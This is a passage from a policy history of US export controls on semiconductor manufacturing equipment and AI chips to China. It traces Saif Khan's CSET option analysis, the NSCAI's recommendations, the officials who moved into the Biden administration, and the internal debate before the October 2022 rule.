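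He arranged his options, numbered 1A to 8, as a decision tree. Governments begin with chipmaking equipment. If the Netherlands takes part, they restrict lithography machines, either alone (1A) or together with other tools (1C). If it refuses, the United States and Japan restrict the other tools (1B). They can also control materials (2) and the software that makes a Chinese fab usable (3). If these controls keep China from building advanced fabs, it has to import its advanced chips, and governments can control those imports (6A to 6C) and cloud access to the same chips (8).

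If the equipment controls fail or are politically infeasible, governments fall back on restricting the software, licensed designs and manufacturing data that help Chinese companies design chips (4A, 4B and 5). China could then manufacture advanced chips but would need foreign designs for them, so governments would have to combine the controls on imported chips with a control on sending those designs to China (7). In the tree, an embargo on advanced chips is no longer worthwhile once China can both design and make them, because it would not depend on anyone else for them.

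Restricting lithography alone is the simplest course. The Netherlands would keep withholding EUV machines, and the Netherlands and Japan would refuse to sell ArF immersion machines. Japan could also restrict the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it. A fab that cannot get a lithography machine for a node has no reason to buy the other tools for that node, so officials would not need to review those sales. American toolmakers would therefore lose business even if the United States imposed no restrictions of its own.

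If the Dutch did not cooperate, Khan suggested restricting atomic layer etching tools, advanced ion implanters, and instruments that measure and inspect wafers. He expected these controls to be more complicated and shorter-lived, because China's best prospects were in tools other than lithography. The United States and Germany would still have some control over EUV, since ASML's machines contain a light source from its American subsidiary Cymer, as well as mirrors from ZEISS and lasers from TRUMPF, both German firms.

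Restricting every kind of tool had two advantages. If the United States gave up sales of its own, it could more credibly ask the Dutch and Japanese to give up theirs. Broad controls would also protect against unexpected Chinese success in lithography. With controls on lithography alone, China could spend billions of dollars a year developing its own lithography machines and, if it succeeded, import all the others. Replacing every kind of tool at once would be much harder.

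The materials in option 2 are photomasks and photoresists. Fabs use up photoresist continually, so an embargo would hurt existing fabs long before their machines wore out. Japanese firms had 90 percent of the market. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of photoresists and two other chemicals to South Korea, which according to Khan endangered Samsung's fabs. Japan lifted the photoresist controls in December, but by then Korean companies were already developing substitutes and looking for other suppliers of one of the chemicals.

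Option 3 depends on the process design kit, the data file in which a fab describes what its manufacturing process can print. EDA companies, almost all of them American, need the kit to adapt their software to that fab, and without adapted software nobody can design chips for it. The sensitive data goes from the Chinese fab to the American company, but export controls cover what leaves the United States, so Khan thought the government might need some other law.

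He no longer assumed, as he and Flynn had in 2020, that China's existing fabs would close their advanced lines. He now expected advanced capacity to "freeze in place or even shrink", and described the idea that China could not repair its machines as more speculative. The machines would take years to wear out, and Chinese fabs seemed to be stockpiling. He pointed to the Soviet Union, which had spent $2 billion on more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and 1986 despite the Cold War embargo. The CIA, an agency of a government enforcing that embargo, estimated that without Western technology, as might have happened under strict enforcement, the Soviet lag of eight to nine years would have grown by another decade.

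### Where to draw the line

Khan compared four possible thresholds for equipment controls. For each, he used the cost model from CSET's 2020 paper on AI chips to estimate how much more China's best permitted chips would cost to buy and run than 5 nm chips. He also estimated the amount of equipment that fabs in China would otherwise buy in 2021 for the nodes each threshold would restrict.

| Restricted nodes | Cost of the chips China could still make, compared with 5 nm | Equipment sales affected, 2021 | Khan's judgement |
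|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | Less than 2 times | None | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too limited |

A wider control leaves China with worse chips, but foreign companies lose more sales, and China has more reason and a better chance to replace the machines. The largest jump in cost to industry comes from extending the control from 16 nm to 28 nm, which multiplies the affected sales by almost seven and raises the penalty on Chinese chips from 5 times to 13 times. Extending it again to 45 nm nearly doubles the penalty and adds only $2.1 billion in affected sales.

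On these numbers alone, 45 nm looks like the best trade-off, and Khan and Flynn had proposed that threshold nine months earlier. Khan now called it the boldest option and thought that 28 nm or 16 nm would be more sustainable. The 25-fold penalty would apply only if China could not make 45 nm chips, but SMIC already had substantial capacity at 40 nm. Chinese fabs had little capacity at 28 nm, although Chinese toolmakers were working on the machines. They had hardly any at 16 nm, and China was making no comprehensive attempt to build the tools. A control at 5 nm would cost nothing because Chinese fabs had no 5 nm lines, but it would add little to the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines.

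A control at 16 nm also weakens the original argument, because the cost penalty is a factor of five, half of CSET's minimum estimate in 2020. Computing that costs $100 million on the best chips would cost about $500 million on Chinese ones, which would deter a start-up far more than a state.

A 16 nm threshold is also harder to apply than it looks in the table. Khan recommended lithography controls partly because each kind of machine is used for particular nodes. But fabs use ArF immersion machines from 45 nm to 7 nm, so refusing to sell them also stops 28 nm production. To stop only the more advanced production, officials have to base controls on other tools or on who is buying. For those other tools, Khan suggested granting licences to fabs that work above 16 nm and refusing the rest. He thought diversion was unlikely, because installing the machines usually requires the maker's help and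 nobody had documented a case in China. As a precaution, governments could inspect the fabs or refuse to supply any company that also owned a more advanced fab.

### Design as the fallback

Khan advised using options 4A and 4B, the controls on chip design, only if the allied effort on equipment and materials had failed, and then narrowly. Under 4A, the United States would restrict the EDA software that Chinese designers use. Under 4B, it would restrict licences for the designs of processors such as GPUs, and Britain would join it in restricting core IP. Chinese designers would lose access to much of the software and designs they rely on, but American and British companies would lose the income. Designers often install EDA software on their own computers, piracy was rampant in China, and controls would not affect copies already sold. Khan thought the best balance might be to restrict only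 the software and designs for the newest nodes and for specialised chips, such as those that train AI.

Option 5 carried less risk. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea would stop their most advanced fabs from giving process design kits to Chinese EDA companies. Without the kits, those companies could not write software for the best manufacturing processes. Losing these partnerships would hardly affect the fabs because the Chinese EDA industry was so small.

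### Which buyers could have the chips

Once China depended on imported chips, governments could decide who in China received them. Under option 6A, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies owned the world's only fabs at 10 nm and below, would each restrict what those fabs sold. Under 6B, the United States would use the foreign direct product rule, which it had rewritten in 2020 to target Huawei, to restrict chips that any fab made with American tools. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei, and Khan took this as proof that the method worked. He still wanted to reserve it for major dangers and for bargaining with reluctant allies, because it imposes American law on other countries' companies. If the United States used it too freely, those companies would start to look for tools with no American content.

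Option 6C would change the de minimis rule so that American chip designs count towards the threshold. TSMC reportedly calculated that American content made up 9 to 10 percent of its 7 nm process and 15 percent of its 14 nm process, well short of the usual 25 percent threshold. Design accounts for well over a quarter of a chip's value across the industry, so the change would bring many American-designed chips under US control.

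As in 2020, Khan wanted to use these options to deny advanced chips only to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies that worked with the military. The October 2022 rule did not keep that distinction. A broad ban would send other buyers' money to Chinese chipmakers, as Flynn had argued, and private spending on foreign chips was far larger than the $15 billion a year that the Chinese chip industry received in state subsidies. Khan warned that such a ban could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. He also noted that the US Defense Department used less than 1 percent of the world's chips and that the Chinese military probably used little more. Refusing to sell to such a small customer costs the industry almost nothing, but the customer can also get the few chips it needs through intermediaries.

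When Lindsey Ford raised this problem in April 2020, Khan had no precise solution. His brief offers a partial answer, a register of AI chips. Exporters would report, perhaps once a quarter, who bought the chips, which types and how many, along with resale and transfers within a country. The register would cover server GPUs, chips built specially to train AI, and reprogrammable chips of similar power, but not ordinary processors, which were too inefficient at AI to matter. To keep smartphones out, Khan suggested a performance threshold that only server chips would meet.

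Governments could then cut off anyone they found using the chips for military purposes, or developing AI unsafely or unethically in a way that could set off "a race to the bottom". Unsafe development was not among the reasons given earlier for equipment controls. The proposal includes no method for recognising it. Officials could learn from sales records that a company owns 10,000 GPUs, but not what it is training on them or how carefully.

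A Chinese organisation could avoid all of these controls by setting up a shell company in the United States and renting computing time on restricted chips from an American cloud provider. Export controls did not cover this because the chips never left the country. Under option 8, cloud companies would have to check the identity and plans of any customer whose purchases passed a large threshold. The customer would need a licence wherever exporting the same chips would have required one. Khan admitted that he did not know which law would allow this. The other countries with large cloud providers would need the same rule, or the customer could rent from them.

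### The conditions

Khan recommended these controls only if all the producing countries adopted them together, and only for items that China could not make. He cited a Boston Consulting Group study that predicted the American chip industry would decline under broad unilateral controls. He argued that even a mild licensing policy could do nearly as much harm as a ban, because customers who fear delays and refusals buy elsewhere. He considered the Wassenaar Arrangement too slow and proposed a new forum of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and Britain.

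Licences for Chinese fabs should face a presumption of denial, and Congress should check that officials apply it. The wording of such a rule matters a great deal. In December 2020, the Trump administration placed SMIC on the Entity List with a presumption of denial for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Nearly all such equipment also works at 14 nm, so almost none of it was uniquely required, and the government continued to judge almost every application case by case.

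Khan largely kept the 2020 compromise for allied companies' fabs in China, with no supplies for new sites, but added the condition that these companies obey the controls on selling chips. He wanted strict limits on the technical data companies sent to China, partly to stop them from helping with repairs, but lenient rules on sharing such data with Chinese engineers employed in the United States. At most about 6,000 Chinese nationals did skilled technical work in the American chip and related industries. Forcing companies to dismiss them would send their knowledge back to China.

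The last condition was about the money equipment companies would lose. A company that loses a sale also saves the cost of making the product, so its loss is the gross margin, or revenue minus that cost. Khan expected fabs in China to spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021, with 94 percent, or $12.5 billion, going to American, Japanese and Dutch companies. At a gross margin of 45 percent, those companies stood to lose $5.6 billion a year. Khan assumed that sales would stay depressed for two years, so a control on every fab in China would cost them $11.2 billion. The cost would be $8.2 billion for a control at 45 nm, $6.3 billion at 28 nm and $920 million at 16 nm.

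He proposed that an agency such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, pay the affected companies these amounts for joint research. Foreign companies would also be eligible, which would help persuade their governments. The cost would depend on the threshold. A 45 nm control would require $4.1 billion a year in compensation, more than twice the $1.7 billion the US government spent on semiconductor research in 2019, while a 16 nm control would require $460 million.

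### Would equipment companies lose little?

The two-year assumption depends on the Brookings paper's claim that orders from elsewhere would replace those lost in China. Khan now allowed for a bad period while production moved, but still expected minimal losses after that.

He wrote that China's subsidies encourage extra purchases, and he counted the loss of those purchases as part of the short-term decline. This is a weakness in his argument, because Taiwanese or American fabs would have no reason to replace orders that existed only because of the subsidies. Those sales would be lost for as long as China would have kept subsidizing them.

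The claim also assumes that Chinese toolmakers would not take over the market. If they learned to supply Chinese fabs, foreign companies would lose those customers for good and could later have to compete with the Chinese toolmakers abroad. Foreign companies were likely to lose some of the Chinese market even without controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls, and that China progressed most in the sectors that no export control covered.

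China's market for chipmaking equipment was also outgrowing Khan's figures. According to Caixin Global's *China Becomes World's Biggest Buyer of Chip Equipment in 2020, Says SEMI* (2021), China had overtaken Taiwan, where sales were $17.15 billion, as Chinese chipmakers expanded in response to American restrictions. These totals include packaging and testing equipment, which Khan's $13.2 billion does not. A US House committee found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) that by 2024 China was spending $38 billion on the products and services of the major foreign toolmakers. According to the committee's figures, reported in California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry*, Applied Materials and ASML each earned 36 percent of their revenue in China in 2024, compared with 29 and 15 percent in Khan's brief.

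Those sales don't show that his prediction was right, because the toolmakers earned the money by continuing to sell to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP complained that country-wide controls had stopped only the most advanced equipment. Nobody has yet observed what happens to these companies when the Chinese market closes. By Khan's formula, a closure in 2024 would have caused a two-year loss of about $34 billion, three times his estimate for 2021.

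He also considered how China might retaliate. The United States bought 80 percent of its imported rare earths from China, and China processed nearly all the rare earths mined worldwide. Khan was reassured by what happened after China briefly restricted exports in 2010. Other countries responded by opening mines, and China's share of mining fell from 97 to 71 percent by 2018. He rated the danger from a Chinese ban on exports of gallium, which some military chips contain, as only moderate because other countries could produce more. He concluded that China was unlikely to take drastic action because doing so would drive out foreign companies, but this assumed that Beijing would weigh the economic losses much as he did.

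Khan wrote that governments should use export controls for security and human rights and never for purely economic ends. But he also wrote that the controls were partly aimed at undercutting China's industrial policy, and he suggested offering to relax them, for instance to cover only lithography at 16 nm and below, if China ended its subsidies. A Chinese official could reasonably read that offer as an economic demand, which made retaliation harder to rule out.

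### China's own machines

How long the equipment controls would work depended on how fast China could build its own machines. In the January brief, Khan gave CSET's forecast that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines, meaning ones fast and reliable enough for a working fab, and might never succeed. The main precedent was ASML, which sold its first EUV machine in 2010 and needed until about 2020 to make the technology viable for mass production. Khan said the timing depended on what China, the United States and its allies did. China has since reportedly built a prototype, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) discusses. This does not contradict the forecast, which was about commercial machines and runs to at least 2031.

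Will Hunt, Khan and Peterson set out the reasoning in CSET's March 2021 report *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. They identified five things that could speed up China's progress: imported components, state subsidies, stolen or reverse-engineered designs, engineers with experience at foreign toolmakers, and fabs willing to test Chinese machines. They thought the Chinese industry was probably too small to spend its subsidies well. Few of the roughly 1,100 Chinese nationals who worked for equipment companies outside China went home, but those who did brought valuable know-how and often got top jobs.

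Most of their recommendations follow from this list. They recommended that the United States and its allies restrict components as well as finished machines, especially the light sources, laser amplifiers and optics for EUV and the light sources for ArF immersion. Otherwise China could import the hardest parts and assemble the rest. They also recommended refusing to sell China any type of machine it did not yet have, so that Chinese engineers could not reverse-engineer it.

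The fifth item on the list works against the policy. A new machine needs years of testing in a real fab before it is good enough to sell, and Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find fabs that would allow this while better foreign machines were available. An embargo removes the better machines and gives the fabs a reason to cooperate. Khan's 2019 warning about giving SMEE a captive market applies here too. CSET responded in March 2021 that equipment controls would also slow China's advanced fabs and so weaken the whole industry around them. Both effects are plausible, and the paper's recommendations depend on the harm to the industry being larger than the help to toolmakers. CSET later found that China's share of the market for tools that polish wafers flat, a minor category, rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023.

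Khan took the argument to Congress on March 17, 2021, at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on competition with China. His *Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (2021) is short and covers much more than chips. He said that the United States paid for 28 percent of the world's research and development and China for 26 percent, but that the United States and six allies together paid for more than half. He asked the senators to fund the CHIPS for America Act, which offered incentives for building fabs in the United States, to support joint research with allies, and to tighten multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. He also wanted tight controls on technology for human-rights abusers, such as Chinese companies that used AI for surveillance, but he did not ask for a general restriction on selling chips to China. He warned that AI systems were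 "fragile and error-prone" and recommended looking for ways to work with competitors, including China, to avoid races to the bottom.

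## From CSET and the AI commission into government, 2021–2022

Two weeks before Khan's Senate testimony, the federal National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) gave Congress and the president much the same advice about chipmaking equipment. It submitted its final report on March 1, 2021, after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was one of the commission's fifteen members. A week later, CSET announced that he was going to the White House. Tarun Chhabra of CSET already worked there, and Khan and Ben Buchanan also joined the administration in 2021.

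### What the commission recommended

The commission's members had much more varied backgrounds than CSET's researchers. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and NSCAI's *Final Report* also lists Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as members. Their companies bought many chips but did not make chipmaking equipment, so they had less to lose from equipment controls than Applied Materials or ASML.

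In its *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the NSCAI thought that controls on AI algorithms would probably fail because the algorithms were already widely available, so it focused on hardware, as Matheny and Flynn had. Its main targets were EUV and ArF immersion lithography machines. It proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a presumption of denial for sales of these machines to China, and that they also restrict specialised parts and tools for EUV, such as light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. The commission expected this to make it difficult for China to build advanced fabs, and to weaken its existing fabs by complicating repairs. Depending on how well the controls worked and whether the allies joined, the United States could later add controls on other tools, such as those for atomic layer etching.

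It is unclear how far the commission wanted the lithography controls to reach. It described ArF immersion machines as capable of making chips at 16 nm and below, but added in an endnote that fabs also need them at 28 nm, which Khan had treated as a separate and much costlier threshold. The commission's stated goal was to stay two generations ahead of China, the same margin a Commerce official had described to GAO twenty years earlier.

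The commission was cautious about chip controls. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors would substantially damage the American industry and could make the country less competitive overall. For the most powerful AI chips, it proposed that sellers certify that their Chinese customers would not use them for human-rights abuses such as mass surveillance. Sellers would also report to BIS every quarter which companies had bought the chips and how many. The commission doubted that rules about end use would stop a determined adversary, and mainly wanted to keep American firms from taking part in abuses. Khan's January brief contains almost the same reporting scheme, but he also wanted to cut off military buyers. Neither Khan nor the commission proposed a general refusal to sell AI chips to China, the policy the United States adopted in October 2022.

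The commission also drafted an executive order with a test for new controls. Officials would have to aim at chokepoints where a control would affect a competitor's military capabilities while doing less harm to American industry. They would also have to estimate how long the competitor needed to develop a substitute, and at what cost, and coordinate with any ally that could make the same product. Under the draft, such controls were meant to slow competitors down, "not stop them in their tracks". Many allies had no legal power to impose controls on their own and left such decisions to the Wassenaar Arrangement or the European Union, so the commission wanted American diplomats to press them to change their laws.

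Some of this material came from CSET. Two endnotes in the section on equipment cite Khan's January 2021 brief, one on the capabilities of different lithography machines and the other on atomic layer etching. The commission cited several more CSET papers in its discussion of how China recruits scientists abroad. But NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) dates from the same month as Khan's brief, which probably appeared too late to be the main source of the recommendation. CSET's earlier work is a more likely source, since Khan and Flynn had made nearly the same proposal in 2020. Matheny could also have made the case to his fellow commissioners.

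Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China that "we realized we had a chokepoint" and that the Trump administration had shown the government had the legal tools to use it. By this account, the commission learned at least as much from the measures against Huawei as from any think tank.

According to NSCAI's *Chapter 14*, the Departments of Commerce, Treasury and State lacked the technical and analytical capacity to design and enforce controls on emerging technologies. By March 2021, Commerce had not identified any technology to control under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act's provision on emerging technologies. Its advisory committee on emerging technologies, made up of about twenty outside experts, did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020. The commission proposed more staff and a network of research centres and university laboratories to advise officials.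 With so little expertise in government, a few people who knew the chip industry in detail could have more influence than their rank suggested.

### What each office could decide

The CSET researchers went to two White House offices, neither of which can issue export controls. The National Security Council (NSC) staff worked under National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan throughout this period. Their job is to advise the president and coordinate policy across departments, according to the Biden-Harris Transition's *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members* (2021). They can propose a policy, bring the departments together to negotiate it, and take disagreements to the president, but they cannot publish regulations or grant licences.

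The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and has less influence over trade. Its main AI document of this period was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022. In a discussion transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan agreed with Gregory Allen that the blueprint was non-binding.

BIS, part of the Commerce Department, has legal authority over the chip controls, but the State, Defense and Energy Departments also take part, partly through committees that Commerce runs. The Operating Committee considers licence applications that the departments disagree on, and the End-User Review Committee decides which organisations go on the Entity List. The White House can also prevail over Commerce. One person told The Wire China that when officials revised the chip controls in 2023, the other three departments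 and the White House rejected a more lenient limit that Commerce had proposed.

The officials who matter most to the October 2022 rule held these posts:

| Official | From CSET or the NSCAI? | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jake Sullivan | No | National Security Advisor | From January 2021 |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET senior fellow | NSC senior director for technology and national security | Announced January 8, 2021 |
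| Jason Matheny | CSET founding director and NSCAI member | NSC coordinator for technology and national security; OSTP deputy director for national security | March 2021 to mid-2022 |
| Saif Khan | CSET research fellow | NSC director for technology and national security | Joined in 2021 |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET senior faculty fellow | NSC director for technology and national security | In the White House from 2021 |
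| Chris McGuire | NSCAI research lead | NSC deputy senior director for technology and national security | In the administration by 2021 |
| Thomas Krueger | No | NSC director for strategic trade and nonproliferation | 2020 to 2022 |
| Alan Estevez | No | Commerce under secretary for industry and security, head of BIS | In office in October 2022 |
| Thea Kendler | No | Commerce assistant secretary for export administration, at BIS | In office in October 2022 |

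### The researchers from CSET

Chhabra was the first to receive a post, twelve days before Biden took office. According to ICAS's *Tarun Chhabra*, he wrote speeches for the secretary of defense from 2013 to 2015, served on President Obama's NSC staff from 2015 to 2017, and had worked closely with many of Biden's senior foreign policy staff. With that record, he might well have returned to the NSC without working at CSET. But his earlier NSC posts dealt with strategic planning and human rights, so his time at CSET may help explain why he came back to work on technology.

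His official biography, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tarun Chhabra*, also lists him as special assistant to the president. He later rose to deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security, titles Matheny had held before him. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview recorded in September 2025, introduces him as head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic.

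Matheny became deputy assistant to the president, NSC coordinator and deputy director of OSTP all at once, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). The first title gave him a higher rank than Chhabra had at the time, and the other two let him work in both the NSC and OSTP. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director of data science, became the center's interim director.

The announcement did not suggest that export controls would be a large part of Matheny's work. In a FedScoop article that CSET republished, an administration official spoke of raising American investment in technology and working with allies to keep it safe. Sullivan had written on Twitter, after the NSCAI briefed him on its report, that the United States and its allies had to keep leading in AI, microelectronics and other fields.

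Matheny left government before the rule appeared. On June 7, 2022, RAND (2022), a policy research institution, announced that he would become its president on July 5. Its statement referred to his White House work in the past tense. He therefore had no official role in the last months of drafting. But according to The Wire China, Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, so Matheny was probably still in the White House when Biden made the main decision.

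Khan had degrees in physics and law and, according to CSET, a decade of experience as an intellectual property lawyer, partly at technology companies such as Hewlett-Packard. He was still publishing with CSET and testifying to the Senate in March 2021, so he probably joined the NSC after that. According to his biography from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, his NSC work covered semiconductors, AI and quantum information technology. He had written most of CSET's chokepoint papers and could now develop the same ideas in government.

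He also worked at the Commerce Department, where he became the secretary's main adviser on AI policy. If he held that post in October 2022, he was inside the department that issued the rule. Neither IFP nor Commerce's page, *Saif Khan; Senior Advisor to the Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, gives the date of his appointment. The best evidence is a biography from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland where he was also a visiting professor. It describes him as an NSC director and lists his earlier jobs at CSET and in industry, but not Commerce, so he seems to have gone to Commerce after the NSC.

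None of these biographies places him at Commerce by October 2022. The available evidence suggests that he contributed to the first rule while at the NSC, and that his Commerce post is relevant to the later rules. He might have moved to Commerce during the final months of drafting, so a precise date for the move could change this conclusion.

Buchanan, who had devised CSET's "AI triad", was a Georgetown professor and CSET fellow. AbeBooks' author biography, *Ben Buchanan*, dates his White House service to 2021–2025. He was first an NSC director, the post more relevant to the chip controls, and then White House special advisor on AI in the office of the president's chief of staff. As special advisor he worked on AI policy much more broadly, including electricity supply for data centres.

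The Wire China reports that "other CSET alumni" also joined the administration but does not name them. The evidence about CSET's part in the rule therefore mainly concerns Chhabra, Matheny, Khan and Buchanan.

### Officials from elsewhere

McGuire came from the NSCAI rather than CSET, though the newspaper names him just before those "other CSET alumni". At the NSC he became deputy to the senior director for technology and national security, according to Schneider and Ottinger's *EMERGENCY POD* (2025). In *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), McGuire told a House subcommittee that he had helped develop export control policy at both the White House and the State Department.

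His presence makes it harder to trace an idea to CSET. Four people in the NSC's technology directorate came from the two organisations that had recommended restricting lithography machines. When one of them argued for equipment controls at a meeting, the argument could have come from CSET's papers, the commission's report or both. The directorate also employed people with other backgrounds, including Nikita Lalwani, a lawyer who covered semiconductors and export controls there during the Biden administration. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nikita Lalwani* gives no dates for her service.

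Krueger, an export control specialist, had been at the NSC since 2020, when Trump was still president. At the State Department, he had led work on licences for technologies covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement and represented the department on both the Commerce committees. According to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*, his job at the NSC was to advise the president and the National Security Advisor on export controls and to coordinate the departments' positions. He also helped form policy on semiconductor equipment, AI and quantum computing, according to the same biography.

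Biographies of this kind tend to present their subjects favorably, and this one does not mention the October 2022 rule. Krueger left for the law firm Akin Gump in June 2022, four months before BIS issued the rule. His career still shows that the NSC had its own expert on export controls for chipmaking equipment before anyone from CSET arrived.

The subject also concerned economic officials at the NSC. The Biden-Harris Transition named Peter Harrell senior director for international economics and competitiveness on the same day it announced Chhabra's appointment. Harrell, a lawyer, had worked on economic policy at the State Department under Obama and had since been a fellow at CNAS.

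Sullivan, who had not worked at CSET, decided how much all these people's advice would influence the president. The NSC staff could not have taken a policy this large to Biden without his support. The Wire China reports that he backed the plan for equipment controls early.

Estevez ran BIS, and Kendler ran the part of it that writes export rules and handles licences. Both worked under Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce. A proposal from the NSC could bind exporters only after BIS had turned it into a regulation, with definitions precise enough for companies to apply to individual products. CSET listed Estevez as a member of its advisory board in 2026, but the listing does not include the date he joined, so it is not evidence of a tie in 2022.

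Kevin Wolf, who was affiliated with CSET, had served under President Obama as assistant secretary for export administration, the post Kendler held under Biden. In 2022, however, he was outside government and had no official authority over the rule.

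## How the rule was made, from the 2021 transition to October 2022

During the transition in the winter of 2020–21, Biden's incoming technology staff were told to start work on export controls for chipmaking equipment, according to The Wire China. BIS announced the rule more than twenty months after the inauguration.

Most of the evidence about those months comes from participants speaking years later. The Wire China spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed thirty-three former Biden officials for a 2026 Carnegie Endowment study, and they warn that some of what they heard may be self-aggrandizing. Buchanan and Chhabra both looked back in 2025 interviews with the newsletter ChinaTalk. Each was defending his own work, and Chhabra had by then joined Anthropic, an AI company that argues for export controls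 on chips. These memories can be checked against a few public statements from September and October 2022.

### From machines to chips

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalls that a small group (Chhabra, McGuire, Khan, Teddy Collins and himself) arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that AI depended above all on computing power. He traces their conviction largely to two events of 2020. First, Dario Amodei and colleagues, some of whom later founded Anthropic, published "scaling laws" for language models. They found that a model's errors fall by a roughly steady proportion each time developers multiply the computing power used to train it by the same factor. Then in May, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model whose abilities suggested that large investments in computing would be worthwhile.

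The group concluded that the government had to move early. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power over time, so a small restriction at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later. If the best chips double in performance every two years, a country limited to 2022 chips would be behind by a factor of two in 2024, four in 2026 and eight in 2028 under the same restriction. The gap grows this way only if the country cannot make better chips itself, so a restriction on chips also needed one on chipmaking equipment.

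McGuire, Chhabra and the NSC's international economics staff looked for the most effective chokepoints and for legal powers to control them. The NSC also worked with the Pentagon, which feared that the Chinese military was catching up, and informally consulted leading AI companies. By the summer of 2021, the NSC's Principals Committee, made up of the heads of the main departments, had approved an internal strategy paper setting out the approach.

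At some point the group extended the plan from equipment to AI chips. It also decided to use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), so that companies such as TSMC could not supply the chips from abroad. The Wire China calls this extension critical but does not say who proposed it. Unlike the equipment controls, the extension went well beyond what CSET and the NSCAI had recommended. The plan included the FDPR by December 2021, when Sullivan mentioned it at a Christmas party.

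### The argument inside the government

An initial plan was ready by late 2021, but the departments then argued over it for months. The Carnegie Endowment found that all accepted the need for some controls but disagreed about how far to go and whether the controls would work. The NSC, the Pentagon, and the State and Energy Departments wanted stricter controls than the Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and the Treasury, the most vocal sceptic.

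Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought China would catch up whatever the United States did. They preferred to keep it dependent on American technology for longer, which would give Washington leverage in later negotiations over AI. They thought cutting off the best chips would make Beijing put more effort into making its own, and China might end up nearly as capable and no longer dependent. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also leaned toward this view. CSET's researchers had made a similar case against a chip embargo in 2020, but they had also argued for controls on chipmaking machines.

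The NSC staff replied that China would end its dependence anyway. They argued that Xi was already trying to replace American chips and software, so continued sales would only help the Chinese military develop AI sooner. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Chhabra said that Chinese industrial policy tends to follow a pattern in which China buys a product until it can make it, then pushes out the foreign supplier. He said that after the American measures against ZTE and Huawei, remaining dependent would have been a bad bet for Beijing. This is a good answer to the hope that continued sales would give the United States lasting leverage, but it does not address the worry that an embargo would speed up Chinese chipmaking. The administration's case therefore depended on the equipment controls being strong enough to prevent that.

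The evidence about industry's role is less consistent. The Carnegie Endowment reports that lobbying slowed the decision, and quotes an NSC official describing a "scorched-earth campaign" by firms such as Nvidia. But it also reports that officials developed the controls in relative secrecy, and The Wire China found that the 2022 rule caught Nvidia off guard. Much of the campaign may therefore have come after October 2022. Carnegie says equipment makers were more supportive because they were less exposed to the Chinese market. That is hard to believe of Applied Materials, which earned 29 percent of its revenue in China according to Khan's 2021 brief, compared with Nvidia's 21 percent in 2022.

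### Biden's approval and the Russian precedent

Biden sided with the NSC. The Wire China dates his approval to early 2022, and Buchanan also recalls 2022 as the year when "we were actually going to do it". The delay until October would make sense if Biden approved the policy first and left the details and date for later, but the published accounts don't make clear how much was still in dispute after he agreed.

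Former officials recall that Biden told them to keep the controls narrow, using phrases such as "use a scalpel" and "be surgical". Sullivan's phrase was "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. Four people remember Biden giving a different instruction on broader economic and technological competition with China: "Go for the jugular."

These instructions conflict less than they seem to, because a control can cover a narrow set of products and still apply to every buyer. In 2022, Chhabra and Estevez both defended the restrictions as limited to the most advanced chips. For a Chinese company that needed those chips, however, the policy was broad. One former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment that "small yard, high fence" meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration".

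In the meantime, the administration had used one part of the plan against Russia, which was massing troops on Ukraine's border in late 2021. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at the Christmas party why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The administration announced sanctions using the FDPR immediately after the full-scale invasion in February 2022.

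By September, Sullivan was citing Russia as proof that export controls could do more than keep technology out of an adversary's hands. He said the measures had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. In October, Estevez was more careful. He compared the controls to an anaconda slowly squeezing the Russian military, but mentioned a recent report from the think tank CNAS that found it too early to judge how well they would work over time. Russia was also an imperfect comparison for China, because allies had joined the measures against Russia but had not yet agreed to do the same against China.

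### What CSET published in the meantime

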